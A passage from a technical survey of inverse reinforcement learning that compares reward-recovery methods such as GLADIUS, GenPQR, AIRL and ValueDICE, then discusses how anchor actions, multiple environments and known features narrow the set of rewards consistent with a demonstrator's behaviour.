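A small undiscounted process with one action per state shows this. The action at s earns nothing and leads to u or w with equal probability. The action at u ends the process with a known reward of 2, and the action at w ends it with a known reward of 0. The true values are V(u) = 2, V(w) = 0 and V(s) = 1. At these values the one-sample error at s is either +1 or −1, so the squared errors along a trajectory add up to 1.

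If V(u) = 1.5 and V(w) = 0.5, with V(s) still at 1, the error at s shrinks to ±0.5, and the next step also has an error of 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the lowest expected loss any values can achieve. The fit therefore halves the difference between the values of u and w, and more trajectories will not correct this. In a larger problem, the estimated rewards of other actions at u and w would also be wrong, because the choice probabilities measure them relative to the known action.

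If we had two independent next states for the same state and action, we could remove the bias by multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one. In this tiny process, we could also average V over all recorded visits to s before squaring. But in a large or continuous state space, the record may never contain the same state twice.

The bias also affects IQ-Learn if an implementation plugs the recorded next state into ψ(x) = x²/4, because the penalty then grows by γ²Var(V(s′))/4. In a deterministic process, such as the running example or any generator whose actions fully determine the next partial object, the variance is zero and there is no such bias.

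### GLADIUS

Kang and colleagues remove the bias by estimating the variance and subtracting it. They train a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s′) from the state and action. The best prediction is the average E[V(s′)], and the mean squared error that remains is exactly the variance. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, minimises the average over the record of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1[a = a₀] · { (r(s,a₀) + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))² }

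The indicator 1[a = a₀] is 1 for anchor actions and 0 otherwise. The likelihood term fits the differences in Q within each state, and the corrected Bellman term fixes the level of Q, using only the steps whose reward is already known. In the process with u and w, the best ζ at s is the average of V(u) and V(w). Subtracting its squared error removes the part of the loss that falls as the two values get closer, so the minimum returns to 2 and 0.

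Training alternates between updating ζ by regression and updating Q with ζ held fixed. After training, GLADIUS computes the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a), so it never needs a model of the environment. It returns the reward function in the family that agrees with the declared anchor rewards. In a deterministic process, the correction is zero and a single network for Q is enough.

The objective isn't convex, but Kang and colleagues prove that it satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so the slope is steep wherever the loss is well above its minimum. Gradient steps can't get stuck at a local minimum with a higher loss than the global one. The typical error in Q falls as N^(−1/2) with N transitions and as T^(−1/4) with T training steps, if the network can represent the true Q and has enough parameters to adjust its output separately at every state–action pair it must fit.

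The table compares GLADIUS with other methods on the simulated bus problem. It gives the average percentage error in the recovered reward, over the transitions that the demonstrator makes. Each trajectory has 100 steps. Rust's method and offline maximum-likelihood IRL both received the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ is an earlier method that groups similar states to shrink the problem.

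| Trajectories | Rust | Offline maximum-likelihood IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119 | 46 |

Surprisingly, GLADIUS does as well as methods that are given a model of the environment, partly because it is given the replacement cost and they are not. In the 50-trajectory run for which Kang and colleagues print every estimate, 443 of the 1,000 scored transitions are replacements. On the other 557, the average error works out at 6.2% for GLADIUS and 3.5% for Rust's method. With 1,000 trajectories the order reverses, to about 0.5% for GLADIUS and 1.2% for Rust's method, so with enough data the known replacement cost doesn't explain all of GLADIUS's advantage.

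The averages are also a poor guide to accuracy in rare situations. In the 50-trajectory run, the manager never kept an engine at mileage 10, where the true reward for keeping it is −10. GLADIUS estimates −13.7 there and Rust's method estimates −9.7. Rust's method is closer because it uses a correct formula, which extrapolates better than GLADIUS's network.

IQ-Learn's objective can't incorporate the replacement cost, so the method couldn't distinguish the true reward from the equivalent ones. Its error stays above 110% however much data it gets, as we would expect if it settled on one of the others. The high error doesn't show that IQ-Learn failed to learn the manager's behaviour.

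Kang and colleagues then added irrelevant random variables to the state, without identifying the relevant variables for the algorithms. With 1,000 trajectories, the error of GLADIUS rose from 1.2% with two irrelevant variables to 6.1% with 20 and 11.4% with 100. SAmQ reached 1.8% with two and 2.8% with five, but has no results beyond that. These are good results for such a large state space, but the convergence proof can't explain them, because the networks had two hidden layers of ten units each, far too few parameters to adjust the output separately at tens of thousands of distinct states.

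### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) splits the problem into two standard tasks, classification and regression. Its algorithm, GenPQR, starts from Cao and colleagues' formula, in which every equivalent reward has the form log π(a|s) + c(s) − γE[c(s′)], so once π is known, only c remains to be found.

To determine c, the analyst specifies the average reward in each state: Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), for chosen weights μ and target g. An anchor action is the special case where μ puts all its weight on one action. Equal weights with g = 0 make the rewards in every state average to zero, without requiring an anchor action. Substituting the general form into this condition gives a linear equation with solution c(s) = −V^μ(s), where V^μ is the value, without an entropy bonus, of following μ when the reward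 is log π − g.

The algorithm is then:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the log of its probabilities, log π̂(a|s).
2. Start with Q = 0. For every recorded transition, compute the target log π̂(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), where the sum runs over actions a′.
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression, and repeat step 2 with it several times.
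4. Return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

This Q is the policy μ's, not the demonstrator's. With the Hotz–Miller anchors, the algorithm recovers the original rewards of the running example. With equal weights and g = 0, the rewards are ±0.69 at A, ±0.35 at B and ±0.17 at the start, with positive values for x, z and A.

The regressions also use a single recorded next state, but they avoid the double-sampling bias because each round computes its targets from the previous Q and holds them fixed. The new Q can't reduce the variance of the targets, so it can only fit their average, which is what we want.

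Repeated regression can also fail in another way. Kang shows that a related gradient method diverges in an example where state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, every reward is zero, γ = 0.99, and 99% of the data come from state 1. The model has one parameter, with V(1) = θ and V(2) = 2θ, so θ = 0 gives the correct answer. Repeated regression diverges here too, because both states have a target of 0.99 × 2θ = 1.98θ, and the best fit to these targets multiplies θ by about 1.94 in every round. Although the model can represent the true values, it can't represent the targets in each round. GenPQR's error bound therefore requires that the regression can nearly represent every round's targets, and that the data cover the states and actions μ would visit.

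The experiments use simulated data with five continuous state variables, five actions and γ = 0.9, and the results are averaged over 100 random seeds. The main comparison is with DeepPQR (Geng et al., 2020), which runs its value regression only on transitions where the demonstrator took the anchor action. When both methods used the same estimated policy and 200 trajectories in which the anchor was rare, GenPQR had a mean squared reward error of 0.91, against 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions instead of five, which left few anchor transitions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

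A wider comparison used 1,000 trajectories and included AIRL, an adversarial method that trains a discriminator. AIRL provided either a policy or its own reward.

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation with true reward |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, cloned policy, neural regression | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR, AIRL policy, neural regression | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR, AIRL policy | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, cloned policy, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
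| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| AIRL's own reward | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| log π̂ used as the reward | 3.40 | 0.37 |

GenPQR with boosted trees did worse than DeepPQR, so the choice of standard tools matters as much as the choice of algorithm. AIRL's reward depended only on the state in this test, so it couldn't have matched a reward that depends on the action. The reward log π̂ explains the behaviour as well as the policy estimate allows, but it came last because the score measures distance from the one reward in which the anchor action earns zero.

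A final test had 20 actions and a second dataset that recorded no actions, only states and outcomes that reveal the average reward. GenPQR used these outcomes to estimate g(s), with μ set to the demonstrator's own policy. With 5,000 extra trajectories, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when using an anchor.

Taking logs makes GenPQR sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities of rare actions. If the true probability of an action is 0.001 and the classifier estimates 0.01, the log is off by 2.3, which is more than the reward difference between x and y in the running example. The experiments prevented extreme values by clipping probabilities at 0.01, which creates this kind of error whenever the true probability is below 0.01. They also used transitions that were deterministic except for random resets at the boundary, so they barely tested GenPQR on random outcomes. The bus experiments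 did include random outcomes, but neither set of experiments compared GenPQR with GLADIUS.

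## Estimating step rewards with a classifier

The methods above start from how often the demonstrator takes each action. Adversarial imitation starts from a comparison instead. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of a second policy, the learner, and its output serves as the learner's step reward. The learner therefore earns more by making transitions that look like the demonstrator's. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL, which repeats three steps:

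1. Run the learner and record its transitions.
2. Train the discriminator a little further on both sets of transitions.
3. Change the learner's policy slightly, so that it earns more under the new discriminator.

GAIL is good at imitation. On most of the simulated robots Ho and Ermon tried, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, even with few demonstrations. These results don't show whether the discriminator's output is a good step reward for any other purpose.

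### What the score measures

Take one particular transition. Let p be its share of the demonstrator's transitions and q its share of the learner's. The discriminator gives it a probability D of having come from the demonstrator. If training uses equal numbers of examples from both sources, this transition contributes

p log D + q log(1 − D)

to the log-likelihood. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

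D = p / (p + q)

The log-odds of this best discriminator are

log D − log(1 − D) = log(p/q)

So the score is the log of how much more often the demonstrator makes the transition than the learner does. (With a discount, a visit t steps after the start counts γᵗ as much.)

The running example shows how much the score depends on the learner. The table compares the 800 recorded trajectories with 800 from each of two learners. One learner picks each option with equal probability at every choice, and the other has moved too far towards x.

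| Step | Demonstrator | Even learner | Score | Overshooting learner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 500 | 400 | 0.22 | 720 | −0.36 |
| start → B | 300 | 400 | −0.29 | 80 | 1.32 |
| A → x | 400 | 200 | 0.69 | 640 | −0.47 |
| A → y | 100 | 200 | −0.69 | 80 | 0.22 |
| B → y | 100 | 200 | −0.69 | 40 | 0.92 |
| B → z | 200 | 200 | 0 | 40 | 1.61 |

The demonstrator's favourite step, A → x, has the highest score against the even learner and the lowest against the overshooting one. The step to z scores zero against the even learner only because that learner takes it as often as the demonstrator does. These scores work well as corrections to the current learner. But a learner that fully maximised the scores against the even learner would always go to x, so GAIL changes the policy gradually.

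The scores shrink toward zero as the learner gets better at imitating the demonstrator. If the learner matches the demonstrator perfectly, p equals q and every score is zero. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every transition, which gives no information about which steps are good. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

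### Getting a signal from an imperfect match

In practice the match is rarely perfect. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, note that practitioners alternate small updates to the discriminator and the policy instead of training the discriminator to its optimum. Someone who wants a reward could keep a discriminator from before the match. It would still contain a signal, but the signal would depend on the learner at that point, as the table shows.

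An entropy bonus for the learner also prevents a perfect match. The bonus pushes the learner towards random choices, and at the solution the remaining scores balance that push. These scores form a reward for which the learner's policy is soft-optimal, and the size of the bonus sets the noise level. Ho and Ermon used a bonus on only one of their nine tasks, and it was very small.

Another option is to average the discriminators from different rounds of training. In *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe how the reward keeps shifting as the discriminator finds new differences between the learner's policy and the demonstrator's, which makes training unstable. They prove that a mixture of all the learner's policies performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, provided that the learner keeps up with the demonstrator on average over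 the shifting rewards. The theorem is about the mixture of policies, so it doesn't show that an average of the discriminators is close to the true reward.

The formula that turns D into a reward can also bias the learner toward longer or shorter trajectories. GAIL's original reward is equivalent to −log(1 − D), which is always positive. At a perfect match it is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for every step, so a learner that can prolong a trajectory gains by doing so. The alternative, log D, is always negative, so the learner gains by ending the trajectory as soon as possible. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) calls this problem reward bias. The log-odds can be positive or negative and are zero at a match, so they don't reward length there, but they don't restore the missing signal either.

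### AIRL

Fu and colleagues keep the signal by building the learner's own choice probabilities into the discriminator. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses

D = exp f / (exp f + π(a|s))

where π is the learner's policy, which we know, and f is the function to train. The log-odds are f − log π(a|s). At a perfect match they are still zero, but now that means

f = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

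since π is now the demonstrator's policy. The discriminator's output is uninformative, but f is the demonstrator's soft advantage.

We can also work out what f contains before the match. The best log-odds are log(p/q), and each share is the frequency of the state times the probability of the action. If f can be any function of state and action, this gives

f = log(demonstrator's probability of a in s) + log(demonstrator's visits to s / learner's visits to s)

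The second term is the same for every action in a state, so the differences in f between those actions are correct even when the learner behaves very differently from the demonstrator. With the even learner, f is 0 for A → x and −log 4 for A → y, which gives the correct gap of log 4. Comparisons of f between states are wrong until the learner visits each state as often as the demonstrator does.

Counting the demonstrator's choices already gives the soft advantage, as Kang notes. AIRL's more ambitious step is to split it into a reward and a potential:

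f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ideally, Φ absorbs all the potential shaping and leaves the true reward in g. If the true reward r depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g = r and Φ = V is a solution.

Whether it is the only solution depends on how the states are connected. Write Φ = V + Δ. To produce the same f, g must be

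g(s) = r(s) + Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

for every action available in s. Since g(s) doesn't depend on the action, Δ must be equal at all the states that can follow s. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If a chain of links joins every pair of states, Δ is a single constant c everywhere, and g = r + (1 − γ)c. This is the recovery result of Fu and colleagues, and Kang sets out the conditions in full.

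| Condition | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| The true reward depends only on the state | Φ absorbs part of the reward, or f can't fit the choices at all |
| g depends only on the state | Every choice of Φ has a matching g that fits equally well |
| Each action has a certain outcome | f varies with the outcome, but the soft advantage does not, so they can't match exactly in general |
| Chains of links join all states | Each separate group of states gets its own constant |
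| The data include steps into and out of every state | Φ is free at states that no step enters, and g at states that no step leaves |
| The solution is exact | f also reflects how the current learner differs from the demonstrator |

A constant left over in the estimated step rewards is harmless only if all trajectories have the same length or never end. Otherwise, it raises or lowers the total reward of longer trajectories, depending on its sign, as in GAIL.

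When outcomes are random, replacing Φ(s′) with its average lets f match the soft advantage, but the split may still not be unique. Suppose one action in s leads to u or w with equal probability, and another always leads to v. If Δ is 1 at u, −1 at w and 0 at v, its average is zero for both actions, so this state can't rule out that Δ. Kang shows that recovery then requires transitions varied enough that only a constant Δ has the same average for all actions within each state.

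Many step-by-step generators fail the linking condition. We can put the running example in AIRL's form by adding a final step that gives a reward of log 4 for leaving x, log 2 for leaving z and 0 for leaving y. The start leads to both A and B, A leads to both x and y, and B leads to both y and z, but no state leads to both A and x. AIRL could therefore recover that the reward for x is log 4 higher than for y and log 2 higher than for z, but not how any of them compares with the reward for A. The same problem arises whenever we can tell from a partial object how many steps it took to build, because objects of different depths then never follow the same state. Each depth has its own unknown constant, so a single cut-off for all depths is still arbitrary.

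### How well the recovered rewards transfer

Fu and colleagues tested the split on random processes with 16 states and four actions, where only state 0 had a reward. AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state, and a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then changed the transition probabilities and trained new policies on both rewards. The policy trained on the state-only reward behaved optimally, but the policy trained on the other reward did only slightly better than random choice.

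They also tried two continuous tasks. In one, they moved a wall in a maze after learning the reward, and only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In the other, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after it had learned to run. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130, while a policy copied with GAIL from the intact robot scored −59. The inferred reward therefore transferred much better than the policy, but training on it gave less than half the score of training on the true reward, which was 316.

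Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. On HalfCheetah, a standard simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the demonstrator scored 1,811. Someone who only wants imitation has little reason to accept this restriction, but without it there is no basis for treating the reward part of the classifier as the true reward.

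Classifying whole trajectories instead of single steps worked even worse. Fu and colleagues tried this with the same number of samples and got a score of −671 on HalfCheetah. They found that a trajectory-level discriminator overfits easily and gives the learner a poor signal.

### Why the learner has to act

The share q comes from the learner's own transitions, so it changes whenever the policy changes, and someone has to run the learner again to measure it. Ho and Ermon needed about as much interaction for this as they had used to train their demonstrators from the true reward. For robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, that can be about three million steps.

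This is not allowed in offline IRL unless the rules of the process are known exactly, as they are in the running example or in a program that assembles objects from parts. The learner can then run entirely in simulation, and the record of demonstrations stays fixed. The rules for a patient or a bus engine are not known exactly.

Reusing the learner's old transitions can reduce the need for new ones. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* trains its discriminator on stored transitions, but Kostrikov and colleagues object that this compares the demonstrator with a mix of past learners, so the current learner may not end up matching the demonstrator. Ren and colleagues instead add the demonstrations to the learner's policy training, which focuses it on good states. Their method still needs some interaction, but much less.

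### ValueDICE

Kostrikov and colleagues rewrote the comparison so that it needs no learner transitions at all. Their method, ValueDICE, starts from a different formula for the same log ratio. Among all functions x(s,a), the quantity

log E_p[exp x] − E_q[x]

is smallest when x = log(q/p) plus a constant, which is the negative of the discriminator's score. E_p and E_q are averages over the demonstrator's and the learner's visits. Only the second average needs learner data, and a substitution removes it:

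x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γ · E[ν(s′,a′)]

Here ν is a new function to train, and a′ is the learner's action in s′. When we average over the learner's discounted visits, the terms at successive steps cancel, as they did in IQ-Learn, leaving only the initial term (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)]. The states come from the demonstrations, and we can compute the learner's action probabilities there without running the learner. ValueDICE trains ν to minimise the resulting objective and the policy to maximise it.

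This removes the sampling problem but not the vanishing signal. At a perfect match, x is constant, so a reward derived from ν would be as uninformative as GAIL's. Random outcomes are also a problem, because the average over next states is inside an exponential. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced that average with the single recorded next state, which biases the training, but found that it worked well enough on their benchmarks. *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning* (Sun, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) lists this kind of bias among ValueDICE's faults and adds that the substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that whether ValueDICE succeeded on HalfCheetah could depend on which algorithm had produced the demonstrations.

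The main evidence for ValueDICE as an offline method is that it beat behaviour cloning when both had one demonstrated trajectory and no interaction with the environment. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) reproduced this result but found that behaviour cloning had been overfitting. Adding a small penalty on large network weights removed most of ValueDICE's advantage, leaving both methods close to the demonstrator's performance. ValueDICE already had a penalty of its own and did poorly without it.

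Li and colleagues also argue that behaviour cloning and ValueDICE are nearly the same offline, since neither gets any guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. They prove that behaviour cloning's solution is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective when γ = 0 and the states can be listed in a table. For a related matching method with one trajectory and a fixed number of steps, it is the only optimal solution. They did not prove this for ValueDICE with an ordinary discount, although the two policies were also close there in their experiments. The proofs therefore do not fully support Kang's summary that regularisation and architecture account for all of ValueDICE's gains.

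The benchmarks also made copying easy. The MuJoCo tasks are almost deterministic and start from nearly the same position each time, so a policy that copies one complete trajectory well rarely leaves it. When Li and colleagues kept only every twentieth transition from ten trajectories, ValueDICE failed even when it could interact with the environment, while *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* still worked. Records outside benchmarks often have such gaps.

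## Extra knowledge that narrows the set of possible rewards

The demonstrator's choices leave one number per state undetermined, whichever method we use to process them. To determine those numbers, an observer needs information that one demonstrator's record doesn't contain.

### Anchor actions

The oldest solution is to assume the reward of one action in every state, as the Hotz–Miller calculation does. In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar showed that these anchor rewards determine all the others if we know the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, γ. Kang's presentation of the proof shows that each step of the Hotz–Miller calculation has only one answer. The log odds fix the differences in Q within each state, so only the level, V, could still vary. Substituting a guess for V into the anchor equation multiplies the guess's error by at most γ, so only one bounded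 V can satisfy the equation. The reward then follows from Q and V.

In the running example, the correct anchors set the rewards for start → B, A → y and B → y to zero. If the observer wrongly sets the reward for B → y to 1, V(B) becomes 1 + log 3 instead of log 3, and V(start) also rises by 1.

| Step | Correct anchors | B → y wrongly set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| start → A | 0 | 1 |
| start → B (anchor) | 0 | 0 |
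| A → x | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| A → y (anchor) | 0 | 0 |
| B → y (anchor) | 0 | 1 |
| B → z | 0.69 | 1.69 |

The mistake also changes the rewards inferred for B → z, which now looks better than A → x, and for start → A, which isn't on a path through B. But every path total rises by 1, so the path probabilities don't change. The wrong reward fits the 800 trajectories perfectly, and you would never find the error from more data from the same demonstrator.

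Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is fair if we only want to explain the recorded trajectories. Once we use the reward in a different setting, the anchor becomes a factual claim that can be wrong. For example, if the agent could now stop at B for a reward of zero, it would do so in one trajectory out of 9 under the true reward, but the reward with the wrong anchor predicts about one in 23.

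An error that is the same at every anchor does less damage, because it adds the same constant to every step reward, which matters only when trajectories differ in length. The observer mainly needs to know how the anchors in different states compare. This knowledge is plausible for Rust's bus engines, because a new engine costs about the same whatever the mileage of the old one. In medicine, setting "no treatment" to zero in every state is a much stronger claim, since it implies that being ill for another hour carries no penalty of its own.

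### Several environments or discounts

Another way to narrow the set is to observe the same reward at work in different conditions. The running example left open whether the demonstrator goes to A for its own sake or for the prospect of x. A second demonstrator with the same reward but a discount of 0.5 can settle this. Their log odds of choosing A over B are

r(start → A) − r(start → B) + 0.5 · (V(A) − V(B))

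The original demonstrator has a 1 in place of the 0.5. The second demonstrator goes to A 56% of the time instead of 62.5%, which halves the log odds from 0.51 to 0.26. The whole preference must therefore come from what lies beyond A, because both demonstrators would choose A equally often if the attraction were reaching A itself.

In general, a wrong reward can fit two environments only if it differs from the true one by potential shaping in both. This requires potentials Φ₁ and Φ₂ such that, for every state and action,

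γ₁E₁[Φ₁(s′)] − Φ₁(s) = γ₂E₂[Φ₂(s′)] − Φ₂(s)

Constant potentials can always satisfy these equations. Cao and colleagues prove that if at least one potential is constant in every solution, the two demonstrators together determine the reward up to an added constant. This condition usually holds when the actions have varied enough effects, because n states and k actions give nk equations for 2n unknowns.

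*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test places the matrices I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side for each action a, then stacks the results for all actions. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1, one less than its number of columns, where n is the number of states. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions.

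The running example fails this test. Even with both discounts, we can add any constant to the rewards of both first steps, and a different constant to those of all four second steps, without changing the observed behavior. We can now compare the rewards of A → x and B → z, but we still can't compare either with the reward of start → A. The same paper notes that two discounts in one environment are enough exactly when a state-only reward could be recovered from one demonstrator. In a deterministic process, this is AIRL's linking condition. So if each of a generator's partial objects has a fixed depth, one unknown constant per depth remains here too.

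To compare depths, the observer needs an environment that changes the length of some paths. Suppose that in a third environment, choosing B ends the trajectory at once. The demonstrator would then choose A over B at odds of 5 to 1. These odds and the two earlier sets together give V(A) = log 5, V(B) = log 3, and all four second-step rewards.

A single demonstrator can be enough to infer the reward if they face a deadline and their reward doesn't depend on the time. With one step left, their choices reflect only the immediate reward and a final reward that the observer knows. Comparing these choices with earlier ones in the same states separates the immediate reward from the value of what follows. Cao and colleagues show that this works in a deterministic process if the demonstrator can wait at the start, every state is within d steps of the start, and the deadline is at least d + 1 steps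 away. But the method requires some time step at which every state is possible, so it fails for a generator in which each partial object has a fixed depth.

Some rewards remain undetermined no matter how many demonstrators we observe. This happens whenever part of the state evolves unaffected by the agent or the rest of the state. A shopkeeper who hates rain orders the same stock as one who doesn't mind it, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity is often harmless, since hating rain wouldn't affect the shopkeeper's orders in another town either.

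*Identifiability and generalizability* gives a rank test for a weaker goal than fully determining the reward: ensuring that every reward compatible with the observed demonstrators leads to an optimal policy in a given new environment. The test passes when observing a demonstrator in the new environment would add no information about the reward. In a simulated grid with 400 states and changing winds, observing four demonstrators under different wind patterns was enough to plan optimally under a new pattern, although it did not fully determine the reward.

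### Known features

The observer may also know what the reward can depend on. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s,a) = w · f(s,a), only the d weights are unknown.

The same paper tests this on a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of those decisions. With 400 states and two demonstrators, the rank was 552, far below the 799 needed for an unrestricted reward. Restricting the reward to three features (sales, existing capital after depreciation, and investment) was enough to recover it exactly, with no unknown constant.

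A wrong list of features, unlike a wrong anchor, can sometimes be detected from the data. The assumption that only A → x and B → z earn anything fitted the running example perfectly. If the demonstrator had gone to A and B equally often and then chosen as before, no reward of this form would have fitted. But a good fit doesn't prove the list right, because other lists may fit too. In the investment test, the researchers had the right features because they had written the reward themselves.

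### How different the environments must be

The rank test assumes that we know each demonstrator's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example that passes the test but is useless in practice. The example has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with none, and γ = 0.9. In the first environment, actions don't affect where the agent goes. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. Both demonstrators therefore choose almost at random, and the exact opposite of the true reward explains their behaviour almost as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 in value, where the maximum possible value is 10.

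Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The changes that potential shaping can make in one environment form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. The subspaces of two environments always share the direction in which every reward changes by the same constant. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle between them once we set that direction aside. It is positive exactly when the rank test passes, and in the two-state example it is close to zero. If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a policy trained on that reward in any environment is within

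ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2))

of optimal under the true reward, where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem and the demonstrators' noise. For small angles, halving θ₂ makes the bound four times as large.

For soft-optimal demonstrators, the factor that multiplies ε̂ also grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is too loose to certify a reward in most real problems. Still, the trend in a gridworld experiment was consistent with the bound. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, and the recovered reward transferred better to a south wind when the training winds were stronger and the angle was wider.

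With a single demonstrator, the reward still transfers to environments that are close to the original. The loss is then at most

(2/η) · max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max}

Here θ_max is the largest angle between the subspaces of the old and new environments. This angle is small when the environments have similar transition probabilities. D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the observer considers possible. More data can reduce the first term in the maximum but not the second.

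This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a small change in the environment can make two equally well-fitting rewards disagree completely. Their theorem allows potentials of any size, while this result requires a limit, D. An observer with good reason to rule out very large step rewards therefore has some protection against small changes in the environment.

### Choosing which environments to observe

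If demonstrations are hard to collect and the environment is easy to change, it makes sense to choose the environments carefully. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies an observer who has a fixed list of environments and each round picks one in which to watch the demonstrator. The paper assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known noise level.

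Their algorithm first goes through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly the best policy would respond to changing the reward in each direction. Directions that correspond to potential shaping get a score of zero. The algorithm picks the environment whose best policy responds most strongly in directions where the demonstrations so far have revealed little.

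After the warm-up, the worst loss over the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the total number of trajectories, and the rate doesn't depend on how many environments are listed. An environment outside the list may have a further error, which comes from reward directions that no listed environment reveals and which more demonstrations can't remove.

The table shows results from random processes with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. After 100 trajectories, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new environments. Each number is the worst loss in value, multiplied by 100. In the first column, all pairs of training environments differ to a similar degree, while in the second some are near-duplicates and others are unusual.

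| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Selecting environments carefully helps when many of them are redundant, but it matters less than variety when they are evenly varied. The last two rows show the risk of having a record from only one environment, since the inferred reward transferred worse than a plain copy of the behaviour. The version without a warm-up did best, although the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

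In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice without a warm-up needed 20 trajectories to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The active method often picked mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. A demonstrator who wanders evenly through such a maze shows that the ordinary squares all have the same reward.

An observer with a fixed record can't choose the environments in which demonstrations are made. But Villin and colleagues also describe a version of their method that selects all the environments before seeing any demonstrations, which could help someone plan what to record.

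### Estimating the reward and the new policy together

Often the observer already knows where they want to use the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) aim to find a good policy for a target environment whose transition probabilities, discount and noise level may all differ from those of the source environment. They use a fixed record from a soft-optimal demonstrator in the source and a second record, collected by any policy, from the target. Neither record includes rewards. An anchor fixes the reward.

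The obvious approach is to infer the reward from the source, then treat it as known when solving the target. Any error in fitting the source then carries over into the target's rewards. If the source value estimate is off by Δ(s,a), the reward is off by Δ(s,a) − Δ(s,a₀), where a₀ is the anchor action.

The coupled approach solves the Bellman equations of both environments as one problem. An error Δ in the fit to the source also leaves a mismatch in the source equation, which can be used to work out Δ's effect on the reward and subtract it. Hao and colleagues prove that this correction cancels the leading effect of Δ. It can't cancel errors in the estimated transition probabilities, and they don't claim that the coupled approach does better on every dataset. For both approaches, their bound on the squared error in the target's Q values falls with the square root of the amount of data. The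 main analysis assumes the demonstrator's choice probabilities are known.

The test of both approaches used a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, with 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest noise level, coupling reduced the mean squared error in the target's Q values from 5.41 to 3.17, and in its state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy hardly improved, as its loss fell from 0.171 to 0.168. Coupling is therefore much more useful to someone who needs the values themselves, for example to score partial results, than to someone who only wants a policy.

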